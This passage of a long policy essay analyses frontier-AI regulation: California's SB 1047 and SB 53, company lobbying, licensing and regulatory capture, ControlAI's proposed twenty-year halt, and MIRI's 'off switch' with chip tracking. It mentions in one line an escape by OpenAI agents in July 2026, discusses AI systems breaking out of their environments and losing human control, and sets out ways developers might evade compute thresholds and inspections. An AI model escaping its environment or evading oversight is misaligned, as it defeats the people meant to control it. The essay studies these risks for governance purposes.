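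Legislators accepted many of the proposals. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm occurred, although the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to stop. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

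OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security, and warned that engineers and companies might leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. OpenAI did object in the letter to state agencies enforcing rules on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but it did not say which safety measure would be unworkable.

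Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill required compliance with "standards that don't exist" and made unrealistic demands of open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta released models for anyone to download, so it could not recall them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Google also sent a critical letter.

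Some of the companies' staff disagreed. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The bill passed both houses of the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give false reassurance, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to recommend another approach.

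### From "disastrous" to disclosure

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, where Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman said it "would be disastrous". He complained that Europe's approval rules often delayed OpenAI's new products there, and worried about governments setting standards too early. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also warned against approval requirements.

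When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves for now, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. But he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval either, so the idea had lost support in both parties.

California's next bill, SB 53, did not require approval. Senator Scott Wiener based it on voluntary commitments that companies had already made, according to his office. The bill required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. The requirement to follow the framework gives the law slightly more force than disclosure alone, because a company that had promised to stop at some danger level would have to do so. But the company could rewrite the promise as long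 as it published the change and its reasons.

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a federal safety agreement or the European Union's code of practice. After Newsom signed SB 53 in September, Meta called it a positive step. Companies that had opposed SB 1047 could accept a law that let them decide whether to train or release a model.

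### Changed beliefs or changed incentives

The record offers little evidence that Altman's position shifted because he came to think AI was less dangerous. In 2023 he had tied licensing to the approach of AGI. In his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so by his own earlier reasoning the time for licences was getting closer. He still expected AGI to create new risks, though he thought the good would outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude.

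He did say that his view of regulation had changed. He told Schatz that his fear of excessive rules had grown as he "learned more about how the world works". He may have been sincere, and the delays in Europe are a real example of the downside of requiring approval, but they don't show that the danger he described in 2023 had gone away.

OpenAI's commercial incentives had changed. Altman told senators that people had seen ChatGPT as a curiosity two years earlier, and that more than 500 million people now used it every week. He had also helped announce Stargate, a $500 billion investment in American AI infrastructure. A regulator that delayed a new model by six months would have cost OpenAI far more than it would have in 2023.

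Trump's return to office may also explain why Altman spoke so bluntly at the Senate hearing in May 2025. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But Trump's return cannot explain OpenAI's first move away from binding rules, because the company opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president and had issued his own AI safety order. OpenAI's preference for federal law cannot explain the second move, Altman's testimony, because Cruz was asking about a national policy.

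Part of the difference comes from the questions Altman was asked. His 2023 proposal would have exempted most developers, whereas Cruz described a broad, bureaucratic system. Altman could have opposed that system and still asked for licences for the few most dangerous models, but he didn't, either in his answer or in his written testimony. Changed incentives explain more of the record than a lower estimate of the risk does, but their effect can't be separated from that of his new doubts about regulation, because both pushed him away from licensing.

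The incentive explanation fits Anthropic less well. In August 2024 it warned that serious misuse might be only one to three years away, but it still opposed most enforcement before harm occurred. It said this was because the science was immature, and it became more supportive of SB 1047 after legislators addressed many of its complaints. It also had less to lose than some rivals, because the final bill required roughly what it was already doing.

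Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman called the government's examination of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model "productive". The examination was voluntary, which makes it a weaker form of review than licensing.

### Do licences protect incumbents?

Altman's 2023 request made many people suspicious. Fortune (2024) described the worry as regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving a few large developers at the expense of competitors and the public. Licensing is a likely way for this to happen because the regulator decides who may enter the market. If an application costs $5 million (an invented figure), it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5% to a $1 billion run. Waiting for a licence is also harder for a start-up with no other product to sell.

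Investors used a similar argument against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in AI start-ups, told Wiener that the bill would put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. A high threshold protects companies well below it, but not one that is about to cross it and become a serious competitor. In 2023 Altman accepted that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw danger in that, but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer developers to watch.

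The large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence that they don't welcome every regulation as a barrier to rivals. It is weaker evidence about their views on licensing, because the bill would have exposed them to lawsuits without giving them an exclusive right, whereas a licence is worth more to its holder when others can't get one.

Regulatory capture is another problem for a plan that relies on licences to halt development. Regulators who depend on the industry for information, or hope to work there later, may approve whatever the largest companies submit. Licensing would then hinder newcomers without slowing the leading companies. Strictly refusing licences would have the opposite effect on competition, because it would stop the leaders first. To reduce the risk of capture, Anderljung and colleagues recommend using independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups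 in writing the rules, rotating regulators between roles, and making them wait before joining a company they have regulated.

### What a licence needs to work

A licensing regulator must have the expertise to judge applications. Anthropic complained that the agency proposed in SB 1047 would have no first-hand experience of building frontier models, and OpenAI warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts. An agency that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one must either approve applications on trust, which would make the licence ineffective, or refuse them all. The second option amounts to a moratorium, which officials would have to defend without being able to say what conditions would end it.

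A licensing threshold must cover the right models and be measurable when the law applies. A release licence can depend on capabilities, because testers can examine the finished model, whereas a training licence has to depend on something the regulator can know beforehand, usually compute. SB 1047 set its initial threshold at 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train. In July 2024 Anthropic proposed giving a state agency the power to raise the threshold, but a regulator also needs the power to lower it as algorithms improve.

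Finally, foreign rivals must either accept similar limits or be well behind. A release licence can cover a Chinese company that wants to sell its model in the United States, but an American training licence cannot stop it from building the model in China or selling it elsewhere. Smith told the Senate in 2025 that 78% of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and that the country whose technology they adopted would win the race. Altman thought the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". The MIRI draft estimates the lead at six months, so a regulator that took three months to review an application would use up half of it. Refusing a licence for years would require an agreement with China, or chip controls strict enough to keep Chinese developers from catching up.

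## A Narrow Path and its twenty-year halt (October 2024)

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, combines domestic licensing with an international treaty. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, wrote it with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They assume that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and seek a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years. They want countries to agree on that response because they see dangers in one country imposing it on the rest.

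The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, called Safety, countries pass laws and create institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that the halt survives rivalry between states and secret projects by governments or private groups. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers work out how to build far more powerful AI that stays under human control.

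This halt begins when a country passes the laws, whether or not a model has failed a test, and Miotti and colleagues want countries to pass them immediately. The measures should hold for 20 years if countries carry them out correctly, so the figure is closer to a design target than an expiry date.

The halt also exempts much of AI. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, ControlAI supported "narrow" or "tool" AI for purposes such as cancer research, economic growth and national security. It objects to AI that can match or exceed people at every economically valuable task.

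### The four prohibitions

ControlAI has since condensed Phase 0 into short briefs for legislators. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists four prohibitions, which apply even to models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke one, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

The ban on superintelligence forbids any AI that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks. Read literally, it is stricter than its name suggests, because it also covers systems only slightly better than people at those tasks, which fall far short of superintelligence. ControlAI wants that margin because it expects companies to use human-level AI to build its successors, and so regards human-level AI as a severe danger in itself. But a regulator can prove that a developer has broken this rule only after the system exists, when it may be too late,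 so the other three prohibitions have to stop developers earlier.

The ban on "unbounded" AI covers any system without a safety case showing that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. For a model that only predicts protein shapes, the developer could point to how little it can do. A general-purpose chatbot may be able to help plan a cyberattack, so its developer would have to show that it never would, and nobody can yet show that with much confidence.

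ControlAI applies this ban to development as well as deployment. Developers cannot reliably predict what a large model can do before they train it, so a regulator that insisted on a full safety case at that stage would have to refuse most frontier training. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, lists the same policy as a limit on deployment only. Under that much less strict version, a company could train a model without a safety case and keep it for its own use.

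A third prohibition, on "environmental breakout", bars AI systems that can escape the environment their developer has assigned to them or reach outside computers and networks. The regulator may forbid such access even where the owner has authorised it. The OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 would have broken this rule. But ordinary products also need outside access. An assistant that books flights has to use airlines' websites, and a coding agent has to download software. ControlAI leaves the regulator to decide how much access is unsafe, so developers would not know what was allowed until it did.

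### The dispute over AI that improves AI

The last prohibition bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. It is meant to prevent companies from handing over much of their AI research to AI, which ControlAI told the US government they intend to do once they can. ControlAI said that no company or country would control what happened after that.

In the comments on *A Narrow Path*, one reader suspected that the rule was not worth including. The reader argued that it would address few dangers that the rest of the plan missed, and would be either too unpopular to pass or, if legislators softened it, too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three prohibitions and relied more on reacting to signs of danger.

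The plan's writers replied that they had narrowed the rule to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. A script that a programmer writes to schedule training runs is not a found system, so it can still be used to help develop AI. The writers said this leaves most software untouched and makes the policy much less burdensome. The reader then asked whether the definition would still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because developers find the weights of such models by optimisation. If so, the reader thought the rule was still fairly onerous.

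Both sides are right about the definition, because found systems are a small part of all software but include almost everything that people now call AI. The narrower definition protects ordinary programs but gives little protection to an AI company whose engineers use a chatbot to write training code.

Legislators could soften the ban by limiting it to improvement that people do not supervise. Wood's list of the plan's policies forbids AI from improving other AI "at machine speed", and ControlAI's briefs refer in one place to "autonomous self-improvement". A ban on improvement at machine speed would probably allow an engineer to ask a model for a piece of training code, read it and decide whether to use it. It would forbid a model from designing, training and testing its successor overnight. An intermediate case is a model that proposes an experiment, runs it and reports back for approval.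 An engineer who approves hundreds of these a day is not really supervising the model, and a regulator would find it hard to decide how many approvals are too many.

Much of the work at leading companies had moved into this middle ground by late 2026. By August, for example, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision. In 2024 the rule would mostly have prevented a practice that had not started, but now companies would have to give up one they already use. This strengthens the objection that the rule is too unpopular to pass.

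Figures like that also weaken the reader's other objection. If AI can do a large share of AI research, progress may speed up without any larger training run, and a law that covers only large runs would miss it. Another reader, who had written a rival plan, thought the main weakness of *A Narrow Path* was that regulators cannot easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. Phase 0 addresses this problem with a ban on AI improving AI, but that ban is also its hardest part to enforce, because a company could have a model search for better training methods on too few chips to attract attention.

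### Three licences

The prohibitions describe what nobody may build. Licences are supposed to let the regulator see who might be about to build it.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Submit a detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses too much risk |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10^17 FLOP/s | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
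| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Keep changes to the model within the safety rules, especially changes that add capabilities |

The limit for a training licence is the figure the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues report that a year earlier, Miotti and the researcher Akash Wasil had proposed a treaty with a threshold 10,000 times lower, at 10^21 FLOP. The higher limit spares far more developers from licensing, but the prohibitions then have to cover everything below it.

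The application licence deals with improvements made after training. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only the main training run or also the computing power used later to improve and run the model. ControlAI partly avoids this dispute because its licence would require a new review for any product with a significant capability upgrade, however little computing power the upgrade used. Products without such an upgrade would get automatic approval.

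The American edition, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, requires the applicant to state the purposes for which it will use the model and the sectors in which it will use it. ControlAI added this requirement because some members of Congress want to regulate AI sector by sector. Without this requirement, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for a narrow use, such as a billing assistant.

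### Ten sites just under the limit

A data centre just below the limit for a compute licence performs almost 10^17 operations a second. Reaching the 10^25 operations that require a training licence would take it 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, with every chip fully busy. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, which would stretch the time to about eight years. Few developers would wait that long for a model that rivals could surpass in the meantime, so the two limits are well matched for a single site.

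They fit badly if the owner can link sites, because the time falls to 10^8 ÷ *n* seconds when *n* sites work on the same run.

| Linked sites, each just under the limit | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at full use | Time at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10 | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 12 days | 29 days |

Such a site is also small. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so the limit corresponds to about 100 of them. Ten sites would hold about 1,000 chips, which a medium-sized company could easily afford. Chips in different buildings exchange results more slowly than chips in the same room, so the actual run would take longer than the table shows.

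A developer that linked ten sites to pass 10^25 FLOP would still need a training licence, because that licence applies to the run wherever it takes place. But the regulator would depend on the developer to report the run, since none of the ten sites would need a compute licence, and so none would have to track its hardware or check its customers.

A workable law would therefore have to count together all the sites that one company owns, and all the sites used in one training run. Ownership is fairly easy to check from company records. Tracing a training run across sites is harder, because a developer could rent capacity from ten unrelated owners, each of whom would see only a tenth of the run. To catch this, the law would have to require owners of small sites to report any customer whose work spans several data centres, or require chips to report how they are connected.

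Lowering the site limit would help too, but at a limit of 10^16 FLOP/s, about ten H100s, the regulator would have to license many university departments and small businesses. The regulator would also have to cut the site limit by the same factor whenever it cut the training limit. If it cut only the training limit, to 10^24 FLOP, because better algorithms needed less compute, an unlicensed site could reach that limit in under four months instead of 3.2 years. At Miotti's earlier figure of 10^21 FLOP, it would take less than three hours.

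### Who would enforce Phase 0

ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators. A safety board would set thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. A scientific advisory group would keep the board informed about new capabilities and risks.

For the United States, the group suggests a new agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats, and the commissioners would serve staggered terms, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. This would make it harder for one president to reverse the policy, which matters because the halt has to last about five presidential terms.

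Fees from the companies could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI thinks this would lead to prompt decisions. Relying on fees would also tie the agency's budget to the industry's activity. The agency is meant to refuse the most ambitious projects, and it would lose income each time it did so unless companies owed the fees whatever the outcome.

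*A Narrow Path* gives regulators more power than the briefs do. They could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke licences, have teams dismissed and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency, the developer or the cloud company would have to shut the model down. One reader feared that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them so much, and suggested letting the regulator shut the model down itself and companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly. The reader later concluded that the plan's hardware controls, which build such powers into the chips, were probably meant to give the regulator this ability once they were in wide use.

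### Phase 1 and its institutions

National laws don't protect a country from AI development elsewhere, so Phase 1 adds a treaty that would create three bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee the common limits and check that members enforced them. An International AI Tribunal would settle disputes about the treaty. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory where members pooled their work on safe AI.

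GUARD grew out of an earlier idea of Miotti's. In 2023 he and two co-authors proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, and with Wasil he suggested making it the only place in the world allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge proposed a similar joint laboratory, which itself could not exceed a higher limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A shared laboratory gives countries something in return for stopping their own projects and gives safety researchers powerful models to study. But it also concentrates the most dangerous work in one place, where a theft or a mistake could undo the halt.

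One reader thought AI companies would be more willing to accept GUARD if it could sell shares and subscriptions as they do. The income might speed up its research, but investors would then press it to release more powerful models, which is the pressure the treaty is supposed to remove.

When ControlAI addressed the Trump administration in March 2025, it described the international agreement differently. The United States would get countries such as the UK, France and China to accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments, and pay their share of the costs. This version fits poorly with the plan's aim of a response that no country imposes on the others, and China has little reason to agree to those terms. It may still have been a sensible way to interest the White House.

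### Phase 2 and the end of the halt

Phase 2 comes closest to giving the plan an exit condition. Researchers would develop a science of intelligence and methods for measuring it (a metrology), and learn to engineer AI that is safe by design. With good measurements, a regulator could know what a model could do before anyone trained it. Licences could then depend on capabilities instead of compute, and a developer could write a convincing safety case for a powerful system. Miotti and colleagues don't expect time alone to make superintelligence safe, so the halt ends well only if this research succeeds.

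Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan with Miotti in November 2024, treats the science as the point at which the policy should branch. He compares four positions:

- every organisation proceeds, but more carefully;
- a single organisation builds superintelligence on behalf of everyone;
- countries forbid the specific steps that could lead to superintelligence, as in *A Narrow Path*;
- countries forbid all improvements in the general capability of AI.

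Wood would start with the third. He would move to the complete ban if the science of intelligence went badly and nobody could tell which improvements were dangerous, and let the single organisation proceed if the science went well. This gives legislators a clearer idea of what they would be waiting for, although Wood doesn't say who would judge the science's progress.

The case for going straight to a single organisation is that no halt can last. Hardware and software will improve until some rogue group can build superintelligence, and it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first. Wood replies that careful people could still lose control of what they built. He also thinks a halt could last longer than critics expect, because narrow AI would help inspectors find secret projects and fewer people would want to build superintelligence once they understood the risk. The point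 about inspectors is more convincing, because a halt has to stop nearly everyone and some people will take a risk even when they understand it.

### How the plan might fail in China

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the AI safety organisation Apart Research ran a policy hackathon with ControlAI in which participants looked for ways *A Narrow Path* could fail. One study from the event examined how China's political system might carry out Phase 0. Bilge and Kasten, two of the plan's four writers, commented on a draft.

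The plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The study's author doubts that China could create such a regulator. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and the government, local officials and favoured companies can all put pressure on them. Attempts to regulate the electricity industry independently in the early 2000s ran into this problem. AI enforcement already tends to come in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities, with uneven results. In the author's scenario, a regulator first overlooks a small misreported training run, then a rigged test. Eventually a company approaches superintelligence, either without the regulator's knowledge or with its help.

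The suggested fix is to require competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators belong to Party-led ministries but work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The study's author considers the industry's regulation a success. This precedent is encouraging about inspections, but a country might have reason to hide a frontier AI project from rivals, which it doesn't have with its best civil reactor.

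Local governments are another weak point. Officials gain from growth and prestige, so they have reason to protect an AI company that brings both. Under China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to shield their industries. This changed only when Beijing bypassed the provinces and sent its own inspection teams. The author sees possible AI equivalents in the company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud data centres of Guizhou. A treaty could copy the central inspections. It could also offer local authorities equipment and training, which would let international staff observe local activity without publicly accusing anyone.

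The third weakness is that companies could evade the licensing threshold. A laboratory could train several models below the threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and merge them into a much more capable one after its own oversight committee had certified that every run complied. For example, five models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would not need licences, although together they would have used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Merged models are less capable than a single model trained with the same total compute. A law could prevent much of this evasion by adding up the compute used for every part of a finished model, provided that inspectors could trace the parts.

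To help them, the author suggests security features in the chips, hardware that logs snapshots of a model during training, and records that inspectors can check against those snapshots. All three need cooperation from Chinese chipmakers and data centre operators. The author thinks the Party committees inside technology companies might secure that cooperation if the Party itself wanted the treaty to work.

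That condition leads to the fourth weakness, that the national government may change its mind. While China depends on foreign chips, it could lose access to them by breaking a treaty. That threat weakens once China can make enough advanced chips of its own. The author adds that the same reasoning applies to the United States, which is already in the stronger position and may see little reason to sign. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, after countries have set up their national systems, whereas the study recommends building in incentives from the start. These could include trade sanctions for breaking the agreement. Members could receive advanced chips with built-in safety controls, senior roles in GUARD, use of the best safety-tested models, and a promised share of the wealth if any member developed safe and very profitable AI.

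The study's proposed repairs include central inspection teams and Party committees, which would make it harder for a company or a province to cheat but would also give Beijing firmer control over a secret national project if it decided to start one. Only foreign inspectors can guard against that, and the study proposes giving them less power than the Party.

Its evidence consists of analogies with pollution, electricity and consumer technology, which show how a treaty might fail but not how likely that is. The same weaknesses also exist in the United States, where regulators face pressure from the industries they oversee and California's legislators weakened SB 1047 after AI companies objected. The author considers a treaty with China possible and suggests that the United States and its leading companies may currently be the larger obstacle. The author also notes that China's central government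 could impose safety rules quickly if it chose to.

### Conditions for a twenty-year halt

Countries would have to act before anyone built human-level AI. In March 2025 ControlAI thought that might be only two to four years away, between 2027 and 2029. Within that time, a legislature would need to pass the law, create the regulator and hire people able to judge a safety case.

The halt also depends on superintelligence remaining expensive to build. Miotti and colleagues estimate that building it would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which would limit the number of developers a regulator had to watch. A reader who checked their introduction's claims found no source for the estimate. Even if the estimate was right in 2024, better algorithms would lower the cost during a 20-year halt.

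Phase 1 would have to follow Phase 0 quickly, because a country that passed the laws first would be pausing unilaterally until others joined, and could lose its lead. Countries could avoid this by agreeing on a date for all the Phase 0 laws to take effect, but they would then need much of Phase 1's diplomacy before Phase 0 began.

Finally, governments would have to believe they were giving up little of value. Wood thinks a global agreement depends on leaders accepting that winning a "suicide race" is pointless and that AI restricted to safe tasks can deliver most of the benefits they hope for. He would guarantee a share of those benefits to countries that limit their own development. Leaders who accept both points are in the stag hunt described earlier, and a verified promise may be enough for them. Leaders who think superintelligence would probably be safe, or that only superintelligence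 could give them a decisive advantage, would still see a reason to cheat.

### What ControlAI has won so far

ControlAI is trying to create these conditions by persuading legislators one at a time. It calls this campaign the Direct Institutional Plan and says the campaign applies the principles of *A Narrow Path* to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to a copy of the campaign page kept by Longterm Wiki, ControlAI criticises other plans for addressing only part of the problem and for proceeding slowly, secretly and undemocratically.

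Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI* reports that by February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and gained the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians. That is a considerable achievement for a small group with such an ambitious demand, but those supporters make up well under a tenth of the two houses of Parliament. No country has adopted Phase 0, and supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting to refuse a licence to a large employer.

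ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

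## Preparing an international off switch (2025)

*A Narrow Path* asks countries to begin a halt at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a smaller first step, in which governments would build the ability to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world and decide later whether to use it. The paper calls this ability an off switch. It has a technical part (knowing where the world's AI chips are and being able to stop them), a legal part (the power to close a project) and an institutional part (an authority that can give the order, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states).

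An authority might use the switch to shut down a single system that had escaped its developer, pause frontier development for some months, or impose a worldwide moratorium lasting decades. The moratorium would end once there was justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence. They mostly leave open how development would resume, but mention a single international project similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

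### An option or a halt in disguise

Governments have to believe that AI is already too dangerous or soon will be before they agree on a halt, but they can agree on an off switch if they believe only that they might one day want to stop. A government that worries mainly about terrorists using AI to make weapons could support an off switch, because tracking chips and guarding models against theft would help with that too. An American official who wants to catch chip smugglers also has a reason to support it. Lawfare adds that companies may sell more if they can prove that their AI systems follow agreed rules.

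Critics may still see the off switch as a disguised halt. Barnett and Scher openly want a halt and present the off switch as the way to get it. Some of the preparations would also restrict AI before anyone ordered a halt. A register of chips would barely restrict a company that obeys the law, but a ban on research into better algorithms would be a partial halt as soon as it took effect.

A government that wanted only the option to pause could build the register and draft the research ban without bringing it into force. But some restrictions can't wait, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If such a model were dangerous enough, switching off the large data centres would no longer help. Keeping the option open therefore requires some restrictions now, which people who doubt the danger have less reason to accept.

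Critics may also fear that a government would abuse the power to shut down any AI project. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could use the switch for authoritarian ends. They would reduce that risk by having many countries enforce any shutdown under rules that bind them all equally.

The paper lists about 400 research questions rather than offering a finished design for an off switch. One is whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow.

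### Four ways the world might go

Barnett and Scher compare the off switch with three other scenarios and rate each on four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", a lasting harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop, then stop together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
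| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states hold each other back by threatening to wreck advanced projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two people who already favour a halt. The top row also describes a world in which countries have managed to cooperate. If talks collapsed, one of the other three rows would apply.

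Barnett and Scher reject the national project because too much has to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of the AI, use it to gain a decisive advantage, and not abuse that advantage. To illustrate, if each of these seven steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would have less than a 50% chance. Racing would also leave little time to notice problems.

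The best argument for a single guarded American project is that it doesn't depend on China's consent. If China won't stop, or would cheat, someone will build superintelligence anyway. A single project could apply one set of safeguards and use its lead for safety research, whereas competing companies would use it to try to beat each other. Barnett and Scher concede that merging the American projects would also make them easier to halt later. The off switch also needs many things to go right, but its failure would more often return the world to where it started than lead to catastrophe.

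Barnett and Scher think the light-touch scenario, which is close to the world of 2025, cannot last because companies would race, foreign governments would steal their models, and openly released models would reach terrorists. Defenders of the scenario can reply that it spreads power among many companies, brings economic benefits soonest and alarms China least. Some of them, following the software developer Vitalik Buterin, would protect the world by speeding up defensive technology. This is a serious alternative if defence can keep up, but Barnett and Scher doubt that it can, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to stop.

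The main attraction of threatening sabotage is that states can do it out of self-interest, without trust or a treaty. States have often sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes, as the United States and Israel did with cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear sites. However, a state has to discover a forbidden project and disrupt it within its rival's breakout time, the time the rival would need to build the forbidden system. AI projects would need security that kept out terrorists but let in foreign spies. The victim would also learn from each attack how to block the next one. If states agreed to inspections to make the arrangement more stable, they would have built much of an off switch.

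Most of this comparison depends on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Barnett and Scher assume it is very hard and might take decades. If it turned out to be fairly easy, the national project and the light-touch scenario would both look much less dangerous.

### The parts of the switch

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures a halt might use and rates how ready each one is. The table shows the main measures.

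| Step | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | Lacks a working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipping and sales records | Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Tracking new chips | Watching for new chip factories; confirming that a factory has shut | Controls on equipment and materials; factory inspections | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
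| Monitoring use | Measurements and limits at the data centre | Chips that run models but can't train them efficiently | Controls inside chips; monitoring software; monitoring of home computers |
| Inspecting sites | Regular visits or permanent oversight; outside tests of models; whistleblowers | Auditors based inside companies | Auditing by AI |
| Restricting training and use | Compute limits; limits on releasing models openly | Capability limits; protecting models from theft; bans on some research | Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks |

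The grades describe technology only. A measure with no technical obstacle may still be politically impossible.

### Finding old chips and tracking new ones

Locating existing chips would prevent anyone from training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Companies' records already account for most of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is.

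Satellites can help find large data centres. One with the capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one set of satellite images, a computer program identified every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that owners could deliberately hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

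A site of that size, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, could perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in nine or ten months. ControlAI would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations, so even a hidden site near the limit of detection could break that rule in little more than a month.

Tracking new chips would keep the hidden stock from growing. This looks more achievable because so few companies are involved in making them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today if countries adopted it, and that countries could stop production altogether if it failed.

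Barnett and colleagues describe a chip production moratorium, a plan to stop chip production completely. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the chips that dangerous AI needs may not exist yet. The plan becomes less useful every month production continues. Rival states could check for themselves whether the factories had closed.

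Governments can practise by enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which a buyer who had resold them abroad couldn't do. Such checks detect violations but don't stop them, so a government would still have to punish the buyer.

### Monitoring use and inspecting sites

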